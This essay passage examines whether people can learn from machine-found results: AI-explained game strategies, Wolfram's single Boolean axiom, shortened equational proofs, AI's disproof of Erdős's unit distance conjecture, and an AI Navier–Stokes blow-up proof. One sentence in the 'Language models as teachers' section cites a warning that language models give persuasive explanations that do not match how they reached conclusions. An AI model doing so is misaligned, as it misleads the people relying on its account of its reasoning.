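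Their program learned a rule for winning in one, two or three moves. It used the idea of a "pair", which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. After your opponent blocks it, you must have no pairs and be in a position where the two-move rule works.

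The main comparison had 29 people in each group. Everyone learned what a pair was, took a test of 15 positions, practised on nine other positions with the correct answers provided, and took a second test. During practice, one group also received explanations based on the program's rules. The second test used rotated and reflected versions of the first test's positions, so it required only limited transfer.

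The explanations made no difference to one-move wins and improved results on two-move wins. On three-move wins, people who had read the explanations did worse than before and worse than people who had practised without them. The evidence for the harm (*p* = 0.005) is stronger than the evidence for the benefit (*p* = 0.028), which is not very convincing because a difference could have appeared in any of the three kinds of position.

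Ai and colleagues propose two conditions for a helpful explanation, which together they call a "cognitive window". The rule must be short enough to learn, and applying it must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule fails the second condition because it only tells players to look for a winning move, which they are already doing. The two-move rule meets both conditions because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. The three-move rule was apparently too long. People may have remembered only part of it, which could be worse than having no rule.

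The researchers measured a rule's length by counting its clauses and calculated how many different rules of that length a learner might have to consider. For this game, their formula gives 32ⁿ possible rules with *n* clauses, or about a thousand for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven, the length of the full three-move rule. Judging by their written answers, online participants could manage about two clauses and university students about four. But these limits came from the same experiment that the window was supposed to explain, so a proper test would have to set them in advance for new people and a new game.

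Few people could explain even the two-move rule afterwards. Online participants who had read the explanations gave good written answers about two-move wins only two times out of 37, compared with one out of 33 for those who had not. These figures probably understate what people knew, because the researchers asked mainly about positions where a player had hesitated or made a mistake, but people who played better still gained little ability to teach someone else.

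People may be able to learn a long rule in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai and Langer (2022) found that people understood some tasks better when they learned them in one order rather than the reverse. In some cases, explanations for an earlier task also helped with a later one. A pupil who has practised the two-move rule until it is automatic could treat it as a single step in the three-move rule, which would then be much shorter.

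### Language models as teachers

A language model can put a rule into plain English, answer a learner's questions and produce new examples, none of which the earlier programs could do. But the experimental evidence is limited and so far discouraging. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, which is a way of choosing the most informative question to ask next. This is only one result, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

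A fair experiment on whether a model's explanation helps people learn would give one group only the machine's solutions and another group the explanation as well, then test both groups on new cases without the model. Learners' opinions of the explanation would not be enough evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they reached their conclusions.

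### From small tasks to expert fields

These experiments establish causes better than the evidence from chess and Go does, because the researchers decided who received which kind of help. But participants' failure to learn a strategy is weak evidence about what experts could eventually learn. The 2025 participants typically finished the study in about 14 minutes, while a Go professional may spend years on a new opening. Experts also have many more concepts like "pair", so they might need only two steps to state a rule that takes a beginner seven.

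Experts' problems are harder in other ways. The strategies in these experiments can be stated in a sentence or two, and the researchers usually knew which one was best. Even for slightly larger planning games, *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) had to simplify the calculations behind the tutor's feedback because the exact method was too slow. Nobody can calculate the best way to plan in professional Go, let alone in mathematical research.

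The benefit of a new idea is also harder to see in Go and mathematics than in the 2025 experiment, where learners could tell immediately from average scores whom to copy. If a new opening raises a Go player's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, it would take roughly 10,000 games to distinguish the improvement from luck by results alone. Mathematicians have no score for choosing which machine proof to study, since a proof checker accepts every correct proof, including those that contain nothing people could reuse.

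## The shortest axiom for logic: a proof people can check but not explain

When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, many mathematicians resisted the result because nobody could go through all the cases the computer had checked. William McCune found his half-page proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 with a general theorem prover, a program that searches for a way to derive one statement from others. The conjecture says that three particular equations are enough to generate Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". People soon made this proof readable. *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (Buzzard, 2025) reports that Allen Mann's account of it takes 14 pages, and that within a year Bernd Dahn had simplified the proof into a seven-page paper.

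In January 2000 Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a mathematical software company, used a theorem prover to show that Boolean algebra needs only one equation:

((*a*·*b*)·*c*)·(*a*·((*a*·*c*)·*a*)) = *c*

A patient person can read the whole derivation, but Wolfram reported that 25 years later neither he nor anyone else had made much progress in understanding it.

### The easy direction

The dot means "not both," so *a*·*b* is false when *a* and *b* are both true, and true otherwise. All other logical operations can be built from this one. For example, "not *a*" is *a*·*a*, and "*a* and *b*" is (*a*·*b*)·(*a*·*b*).

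Anyone can check that the equation is true of logic. For example, suppose *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false. Then *a*·*b* is false, so (*a*·*b*)·*c* is true, because *a*·*b* and *c* are not both true. In the other half, *a*·*c* is true, so (*a*·*c*)·*a* is false and *a*·((*a*·*c*)·*a*) is true. Both halves are true, so the left side is false, which matches *c*.

A short argument covers the seven remaining rows. If *c* is false, both halves are true whatever *a* and *b* are, so the left side is false. If *c* is true, the first half is true only when *a* and *b* are both true, and the second half only when *a* is false. The two halves can't both be true, so the left side is true. A person who follows this argument knows why the equation holds and could explain it to somebody else.

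### Getting logic back from one equation

The hard part is to show that every law of logic follows from the equation alone. One of these laws is commutativity, *a*·*b* = *b*·*a*. It is obvious from the meaning of "not both", but the derivation can't use that meaning. It can assume only that the dot is some operation that obeys the axiom.

Most true equations are too weak for this. Commutativity is true of "not both", but also of ordinary addition, so nobody could derive the rest of logic from it. Wolfram searched for stronger equations by discarding any that also held for an operation that doesn't obey the laws of logic. MathWorld's *Wolfram Axiom* reports that he started with 288,684 equations containing six dots and three variables. Tests with operations on up to three values left 296 of them, and tests with four values left 100, of which 25 were essentially different. But no number of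 such tests can prove that an equation is strong enough, because an operation on more values might still satisfy it without obeying those laws.

Wolfram sent the 25 candidates to McCune's group at Argonne National Laboratory. McCune, Veroff and colleagues proved in *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (2002) that two of them work, including the mirror image of the equation above, and that no shorter equation does.

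The proof that nothing shorter works also relied on a computer, but a person can explain the crucial part. The group's programs reduced all the shorter candidates to eight equations, each of the form (*y*·*x*)·(*x*·*w*) = *x*, where *w* stands for some longer expression. Another program then found an operation on four values that satisfies all eight but is not commutative. McCune and colleagues print it as a table of 16 arbitrary-looking numbers, but the table follows a simple rule if the four values are called 00, 01, 10 and 11. To combine two values, write the last digit of the second and then the first digit of the first. So 00·01 is 10, while 01·00 is 00. In (*y*·*x*)·(*x*·*w*), each bracket keeps one digit of *x*, and combining the brackets puts the two digits back in order. The result is *x* whatever *y* and *w* are, so the operation satisfies all eight equations.

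### Steps without a plan

The derivation of logic from Wolfram's axiom has no such summary. Each step combines two equations to make a third. In the simplest kind of step, the prover uses one equation to replace part of the other with an equal expression. For example, it combines *a*·*a* = *a*·((*a*·*a*)·*a*) with (*a*·*a*)·*a* = *a*·(*a*·*a*) to get *a*·*a* = *a*·(*a*·(*a*·*a*)).

The harder kind of step is to find an expression that the equations can rewrite in two ways. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) give a small example in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*. Suppose applying *f* twice is the same as applying *g* once, so *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*). In *f*(*f*(*f*(*x*))), replacing the inner pair gives *f*(*g*(*x*)) and replacing the outer pair gives *g*(*f*(*x*)), so these two results must be equal. Such an expression is easy to spot here, but much harder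 when the expressions have dozens of symbols and the variables in both equations need adjusting before they match.

In January 2025 Wolfram published *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, a long study of the derivation. The version he examines takes 307 steps to reach three standard axioms for logic that Henry Sheffer published in 1913. Proving commutativity (*a*·*b* = *b*·*a*) alone takes 104 steps. The prover derives intermediate equations, called lemmas, of up to 60 symbols. Without lemmas, proving commutativity from the axiom alone would take 83,314 steps.

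A mathematician who writes a proof usually tells the reader what each lemma is for. In this proof, it is hard to see even why the prover kept some lemmas and dropped others. The harder kind of step produces 24 lemmas directly from the axiom, and the proof of commutativity uses four of them. At the next stage it produces 31,431, and the proof uses 13. Few of the useful ones resemble anything in the mathematical literature. A reader who has checked 50 steps can be certain they are all correct and still not know whether they bring the proof any closer to its conclusion. Kasparov's team had the same difficulty with the 200-move chess ending, in which they could not tell which of two positions came first.

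### Eighteen steps

One might still blame the length, since 104 steps are a lot to keep in mind. But McCune and colleagues printed a much shorter derivation for the other equation they proved:

(*x*·((*y*·*x*)·*x*))·(*y*·(*z*·*x*)) = *y*

They shortened their program's first proof by repeatedly forbidding it to use certain lemmas, so that it had to find a way around them. The result takes 66 steps to derive all of Sheffer's axioms, and commutativity depends on only 18 of these. The last of the 18 combines two lemmas:

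*x*·((*y*·*x*)·*x*) = *y*·*x*

*x*·((*y*·*x*)·*x*) = *x*·*y*

The left sides are identical, so *y*·*x* = *x*·*y*. Anyone can follow this, but it is hard to say why a person looking for a proof would aim for *x*·((*y*·*x*)·*x*). The earlier lines, which begin with an equation containing 19 letters, don't help.

A proof can be short enough to read and still explain almost nothing. A person could check these 18 steps in an afternoon and memorize them in a week, whereas nobody could read all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof in that time. They could then reproduce the derivation perfectly, but this would be imitation, and they would still have no idea how to start on a different equation.

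People did supply a rough outline of the derivation. Robert Veroff had shown that commutativity together with any one of Wolfram's 25 candidates is enough to generate logic. A reader who knows this can see why proving commutativity is useful, and that most of what remains unexplained is how the prover does it.

### What Wolfram tried

Wolfram wanted a proof that a person could follow and reproduce, ideally with a moment of "aha!" He first looked at notation, since "not both" is an unfamiliar operation and the proof might look simpler in other terms. He listed the most common expressions in the lemmas, but concluded that naming them would hardly shorten the proof or make it clearer.

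He then looked for lemmas that would be worth learning because many proofs use them. His program proved 1,341 small theorems from the axiom. Together the proofs used about 1,200 different lemmas, 49 of which appeared in every proof. Many of these 49 were long, hard-to-remember equations that the prover derived at the start. When he let it assume all 49, the proof of commutativity shrank from 104 steps to 51 lemmas but was no easier to understand.

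In another of Wolfram's experiments, the prover needed 56 steps to prove a small theorem from the axiom. It needed 18 when it could also assume commutativity, and nine when it had one more lemma as well. He still found the nine-step proof remarkably hard to follow.

He also tried to interpret the lemmas by checking which operations satisfy each one. There are 16 operations that combine two true-or-false values. Two of them, "not both" and "neither", satisfy Wolfram's axiom, while eight satisfy commutativity. If the lemmas leading from the axiom to commutativity had loosened the restrictions in an orderly way, this might have shown how the proof worked, but he found no obvious pattern.

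Language models did no better. When he asked one for a proof, it assumed that (*a*·*b*)·*c* always equals *a*·(*b*·*c*), which is false for "not both" when *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false. When he supplied the proof and asked for an explanation, the models described the problem well in general terms. When he pressed for details, they eventually just repeated what he had given them. They also suggested links between the lemmas and other parts of algebra, but none quite fitted.

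Wolfram concludes that the theorem probably has no explanation and "just happens to be true". He thinks it is an example of what he calls computational irreducibility, where the only way to find out what a process does is to carry out every step. He expects that if many theorems are like this, mathematics will become more like an experimental science, with people using results without knowing why they hold.

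Wolfram's failed attempts are reasonable evidence that no simple change of notation will help, but much weaker evidence that no explanation exists. He did not prove that the theorem is irreducible. He found that his prover often misses shorter proofs. It typically needed four steps to prove equations he knew could be proved in two, and in one case it took 15. We may therefore learn more about the program than about the theorem by studying one program's output. Wolfram leaves room for a new abstract idea, of the kind that mathematicians have sometimes taken centuries to find, and has made understanding the proof an open challenge.

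### Choosing better lemmas

Work on similar equations gives some reason to expect progress. In 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to work out which simple equations imply which others. One of its results is that

*x* = *x*·(*y*·((*z*·*x*)·*y*)) implies *x* = *x*·(*y*·(*z*·(*x*·*z*)))

where the dot can now be any operation. The theorem prover Vampire found a proof of 62 steps that nobody could make sense of, and Tao (2025), in *A (semi)-autoformalization challenge*, asked for alternatives.

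Kondylidou and colleagues built a program called Krympa in response. It runs two provers to reprove each lemma in a machine's proof, sometimes from the axiom alone, sometimes using earlier lemmas, and sometimes in a more general form. It then looks for the shortest way to combine the resulting proofs. Krympa cut the 62 steps to 20. On 117 other long proofs from the project, its best settings reduced the average from 26.3 steps to 11.4, and one proof went from 151 steps to 10.

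The ten-step proof is also easier to grasp, because it depends on a lemma that a person can put into words. The lemma is *y* = *x*·(*x*·(*y*·*y*)), which means that combining *x* with *y*·*y*, and then combining *x* with the result, always gives back *y*. The last seven steps use the lemma four times.

Michael Kinyon answered Tao's challenge by proving something stronger. He showed in 24 steps that Tao's first equation implies *x*·*y* = *x*, so the operation always returns its left input. The second equation is then obvious, because everything after the first *x* can be ignored. Kinyon's proof is slightly longer than Krympa's but explains more, because it shows what kind of operation the first equation describes. It still doesn't explain why the operation has to be so simple.

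People have also rewritten such proofs by hand. Le Floch (2025), in *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2*, gave a readable proof of an implication that previously had only computer-assisted proofs, though he took the idea for some lemmas from a theorem prover.

Kondylidou and colleagues counted steps and did not test people, so their results don't show that readers understand the new proofs better. Wolfram's nine-step example suggests that a proof with few steps can still be hard to understand. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) targets memory load, which is more promising than step count because a reader has to remember earlier lemmas while following the current step.

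Nobody seems to have published a clearer proof of Wolfram's axiom. Kondylidou and colleagues tested Krympa on equations from the first phase of Tao's project, which have at most four dots on either side, while Wolfram's axiom has six. The language models Wolfram tried date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are far better at mathematics, so the test is worth repeating. Few people have had much reason to work on the problem, because logicians have more convenient axioms.

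Any proposed explanation of why Wolfram's axiom works can be tested on similar equations. Someone who understands the explanation should be able to judge, better than by guessing, which of them are strong enough to serve as an axiom for all of logic. McCune and colleagues left 16 other equations of the same length undecided. In 2003, Thomas Hillenbrand used a theorem prover to show that two of these also generate all of logic, and a counterexample ruled out a third (McCune, Veroff and colleagues 2000, accompanying web page).

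## Machine-found mathematics that people went on to use: from knots to unit distances

Mathematicians have gained much more from some other machine discoveries than from the proof of Wolfram's axiom. In at least four cases between 2021 and 2026, they took what a program had produced, worked out why it held, and then proved results that the program had not.

### Three earlier cases

In mathematics a knot is a closed loop of string, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one pulls the loop. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume, while others come from algebra. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, trained a neural network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. It was right far more often than chance. The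 team then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction and found that most of the influence came from three of them. Juhász and Lackenby combined the three into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it stays close to twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume. This was false as first stated, but they found where it failed. The network had supplied only a pattern, which they had to understand before they could prove a corrected version of the conjecture.

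DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) has a language model write short programs, scores what they build, and returns the best programs to the model to improve. The cap set problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line, where the grid has three positions in each dimension and lines wrap around its edges. In eight dimensions, FunSearch raised the record from 496 points to 512. Because it produced a program and not just a list of points, people could read how the program built the set. In the code for a related twelve-dimensional problem, the researchers noticed that the solution did not change when they rotated the coordinates within four groups of three. They then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry and got better results.

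In 2025 Terence Tao and three co-authors tried a successor, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. One concerned Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. AlphaEvolve's attempts suggested a way to build small Nikodym sets, and Tao used the idea to write a proof himself, covering all dimensions from three upwards.

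The mathematicians in these cases could look directly at what the program had found, whether it was three inputs, a few lines of code or a pattern of points. In May 2026, an AI model produced a complete proof about point arrangements that nobody can draw.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Rescaling the grid can give more. For example, if 64 points sit at the centers of a chessboard's squares, and each square is one unit wide, 112 pairs are one unit apart. But 168 pairs are a knight's move apart, a distance of √5 units, so shrinking the board by a factor of √5 gives 64 points with 168 unit distances.

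Larger grids allow longer distances that occur in more directions. A point well inside the grid has 4 others at distance 1, 8 at distance √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. These numbers are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count. The distance grows too, from about 2 squares to 8 to 33, so the grid has to be much bigger. With the best balance between the two, Erdős got

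*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs

for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, although very slowly. Erdős conjectured that nothing could do essentially better, so that for any fixed *ε* above zero the number of pairs eventually stays below *n*^(1 + *ε*).

He could prove only that it is at most about *n*^(3/2), which follows because two circles of radius 1 cross at no more than two points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this bound to about *n*^(4/3) in 1984, and it has hardly improved since. One reason to believe the conjecture was that, according to OpenAI (2026), mathematicians had shown that it holds, in some sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, thinks it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

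On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed *δ* > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) unit distances.

### How the disproof works

The doubling in Erdős's grid has an algebraic explanation. Each grid point corresponds to a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. 5 is not prime among these numbers, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and likewise 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 always gives a number of length √65. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives 16 directions. Each additional prime that factors this way doubles the number of directions, because it adds another choice between two factors.

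The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of an equation, as in the numbers *p* + *q*√5, where *p* and *q* are fractions. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, which is two in this example. An ordinary prime can break into more factors in a larger field. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, a single prime breaks into *f* pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations. Getting that many combinations in Erdős's grid takes *f* primes.

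A number in such a field also has *f* positions in the plane, because the solutions of the equation can trade places, as √5 and −√5 can. The construction takes the field's whole numbers, suitably scaled, keeps those whose positions all lie within fixed limits, and plots one position of each. It uses a special type of field in which a number of length 1 in one position has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point moves every position by one unit, so a point that starts at least one unit inside the limits stays within them. Each of these numbers therefore gives many points a partner one unit away.

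One obstacle is that the "factors" in these fields are often ideals, which stand in for factors that don't exist as numbers, so a combination of them may not correspond to any number. But the combinations fall into a limited number of classes. If there are many more combinations than classes, some class must contain many of them, and the ratio of two combinations in the same class does correspond to a number. The other obstacle is that the whole numbers of the field may be spread too thinly for many to fall within the limits.

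Both problems get worse as the degree grows. In certain sequences of fields, called class field towers, they get worse only by a limited factor for each unit increase in *f*. Number theorists have known how to build infinite towers of this kind since the 1960s, using a theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich. They also knew how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of the tower.

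The numbers of points and of partners per point then both grow exponentially with *f*. As an invented example, suppose each step multiplies the points by 1,000 and the partners by 2. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each of *n* points has about *n*^0.1 partners, however large *n* becomes. In Erdős's grid, the corresponding exponent approaches zero as *n* grows.

### The step that specialists had not taken

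Number fields were an obvious place to look for a better grid, at least for a number theorist. Will Sawin explains in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, that the natural approach is to choose one field and take more and more of its points. He calculated that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses. Someone who tried it would see no sign that the choice of field matters, and so would have no reason to try a sequence of fields. The model instead kept the limits on size fixed while the degree of the field grew.

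Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Even someone with the right idea must decide how big the primes should be, how large a region to take, and how completely the primes should break up. Arul Shankar adds that number theorists often fix a prime and vary the field, but much less often use a tower of fields in a setting like this. The model's recorded reasoning describes enormous degree as perhaps "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples."

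Many people had also been working in the wrong direction. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought a little about the problem but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks that a human discoverer would have needed to spend a lot of time on the question, assume Erdős was wrong, believe that number fields would help, and know enough about class field towers. Few people would have met even two of those conditions.

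### From the model's proof to a few pages

Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. They then asked Daniel Litt to look at it because he knew the number theory. Litt says he was soon convinced. The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, but people used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the exposition before outsiders read it.

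Nine mathematicians, including Litt, published a shorter proof alongside the announcement. The model had used several primes and had to balance their number against the spread of the whole numbers. Sawin saw that one prime is enough if its factors are raised to high powers, because each pair then gives many more than two choices. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. Alon and colleagues call the model's balancing argument "unnecessarily subtle". Their own proof takes about four pages, and Wang says a reader needs one or two semesters of graduate number theory to follow it. Nobody has published a record of how long the work took, but Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, so the discovery, checking and rewriting probably took less than five weeks in total.

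People who can change a proof in this way have done more than check it, because they have to know what each part is for to tell which parts they can replace.

The model gave no value for *δ*. The simplified proof gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, because it was written to be simple and not to give a good bound. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised this to 0.014114 within days, partly by letting the primes break up less completely, which makes suitable fields easier to find. With this exponent, the average number of partners per point grows by about 1% each time the number of points doubles, while the 1984 upper bound would allow 26%. A public table of records, *Erdős unit distance exponent*, lists 0.0346749, which Naslund reached later in May with help from ChatGPT, but marks it as unverified.

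### New problems for the same method

A better exponent for the same problem is limited evidence of transfer. The sum-product conjecture, a different problem, is a more demanding test. Pairs of numbers from 1, 2, 3 and 4 have 7 different sums and 9 different products, if a number can be paired with itself. Pairs from 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for any large set of *n* numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to *n*². In the same month as OpenAI's announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets in which both counts are smaller than *n*² by a factor of a fixed power of *n*.

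Bloom and colleagues also used fields of growing degree, but with a different construction. They took a box of whole numbers in the field and multiplied its members by "units", whole numbers whose reciprocals are also whole numbers. The number of different products is limited because products of units are also units. If the units are not too large, the sums also stay inside a box of limited size. The construction requires less number theory than the unit distance disproof. Bloom and colleagues say that OpenAI's result inspired them to return to the problem, and that the main ideas were almost entirely human. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma.

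Cosmin Pohoata announced another disproof on his blog on 1 June. György Elekes had conjectured that a polynomial in two variables, applied to every pair from a set of *n* numbers, gives nearly *n*² different values unless it is essentially a sum or product. Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, shows that *x* + *y* + (*x* − *y*)² is a counterexample. He starts from *Q*(*x* + *y*) + (*x* − *y*)², where *Q* is a product of chosen primes. The first term is divisible by each of these primes, so the whole expression leaves the same remainder as a square. For the prime 3, this allows only two of the three possible remainders. In a field of degree *d* where 3 splits into *d* distinct prime factors, the restriction applies once for each factor, leaving only a fraction (2/3)^*d* of the possibilities. Rescaling the numbers then removes *Q* from the formula. Pohoata describes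 this as a general mechanism, in which a small restriction builds up across many factors until it reduces the number of values by a factor of a fixed power of *n*.

By the summer the method had reached people outside number theory. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) applies the same kind of number fields to a computer science question about how much two parties must tell each other to compute an answer. It needs only two facts about these fields, and states them without defining the discriminant, which measures how thinly a field's whole numbers are spread. Solymosi (2026), in *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems*, combines the first two constructions into one set with many unit distances and few sums and products.

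Mathematicians also worked out the method's limits. In the companion paper, Sawin had already explained why it probably wouldn't help with two related problems, unit distances in three dimensions and the number of distinct distances in the plane. In both cases, each prime contributes too little to offset the losses from a high degree. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) proves that sets built the way Bloom and colleagues built theirs cannot disprove the conjecture inside any one fixed field. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) also uses fields of high degree, but according to its introduction they play a very different part there, and no tower is needed. This is good evidence of understanding, because someone who had only imitated the model's proof could not have told when its ingredients were necessary.

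### Was it only a combination of known ideas?

Each main ingredient had appeared in earlier work on other problems. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes of ideals, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which chosen primes split completely. According to Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős*, Kevin Buzzard said the key ideas were already in the literature but combining them took real ingenuity. Shankar goes further and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

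Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had been asked to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent studying the model's solution. But she adds that without the model's claim, nobody would have had a reason to assemble them. Her estimate can no longer be tested. Tsimerman's failed attempt counts somewhat against it, though he worked only briefly. He also warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

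To make the disagreement more precise, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* binary digits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because without the hints the expert could try all 2^*k* possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Sawin, who supplied the last hint, thought it would help a lot but probably not be enough. Gowers, who admits that he is "speculating wildly", guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than for the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly settled Erdős's distinct distances problem. The measure is about how hard a proof is to find, but a proof that an expert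 can rebuild from three hints should also be easy for that expert to learn.

A second system's result somewhat supports the view that the ideas were within reach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a program based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, found the same central structure after 15 rounds of exploration. However, the program's developers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they knew the effort was likely to be worthwhile.

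Other objections concern what the result is worth and who should get the credit. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand discrete geometry better. The disproof shows how much number theory has to offer, but it contains none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Wood points out that the announcement omits all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and that the model's paper does not properly cite earlier work. A human author could claim not to know that work, but the model had in some sense absorbed the literature. Wang asks whether mathematicians who post their papers freely meant them for this use.

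### Why people could learn it

The proof's shortness doesn't fully explain this, since the 18-step derivation of commutativity is even shorter. But number theorists already had names and uses for the intermediate steps of this proof. When they read that a tower keeps the whole numbers from spreading out too thinly, they knew why that would be useful in such a proof.

The mathematicians learned from the argument, which each of them could take apart and test against fields they knew. The FunSearch researchers had learned from looking at an example, but nobody has plotted this arrangement. With Sawin's exponent, and ignoring constants, the factor *n*^*δ* reaches 2 only when there are about 2 × 10²¹ points.

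It helped a great deal that some mathematicians were already prepared to understand the proof. Sawin could say exactly why the usual approach fails, and Tsimerman had run into the difficulty himself. Gowers, a highly accomplished mathematician, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Litt, Shankar and Wood had that background, though they knew little or nothing of the problem's history. The proof was therefore easy to learn for a fairly small group, and it spread further after members of that group and others wrote simpler accounts.

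The rewritten proof was also short, which Wang says made checking it relatively smooth. He thinks people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been even a bit longer.

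## Navier–Stokes and the autumn 2026 releases: correct proofs that few could read

Mathematicians had a four-page version of the unit distance disproof within weeks. OpenAI's next famous result, in September 2026, was 166 pages long. Specialists were still trying to follow it two months later, although few doubted it was correct.

### Can a fluid reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The main one applies Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, at every point of the fluid:

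∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure and *ν* the viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right side adds the forces on that piece: the push from high pressure towards low, the drag of the neighbouring fluid, and any outside force *f*, such as the push of a propeller. A second equation, ∇ · *u* = 0, means the fluid does not compress.

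Engineers use these equations every day, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. It could instead develop a singularity, or "blow-up", in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof either that flows with no outside force always stay smooth (statements A and B, for infinite space and for a repeating pattern), or that some flow breaks down, if necessary under a smooth outside force (statements C and D).

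OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti". The fluid's speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof within 88 hours of the project's start. GPT-6 Astra, an already released OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. OpenAI's Lean collection, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives the theorem for infinite space: for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever. This leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

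The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved the next day, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026). The institute's prize rules require a recognised publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

### What specialists can explain

If the force can be anything, one can easily make a fluid blow up on paper by choosing an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite, putting it into the equation and solving for the force *f*. But the force will usually become infinite too, which makes the blow-up unsurprising. It is much harder to find a flow in which the other terms become enormous but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

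Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes a strategy for this that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. They build an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution with a singularity. A simpler sum shows how smooth pieces can do this. The waves sin *x*, ½ sin 2*x*, ¼ sin 4*x* and so on are each smooth, and their total height never exceeds 2. But every wave adds a slope of 1 at *x* = 0, so the slope there grows without limit with each added wave.

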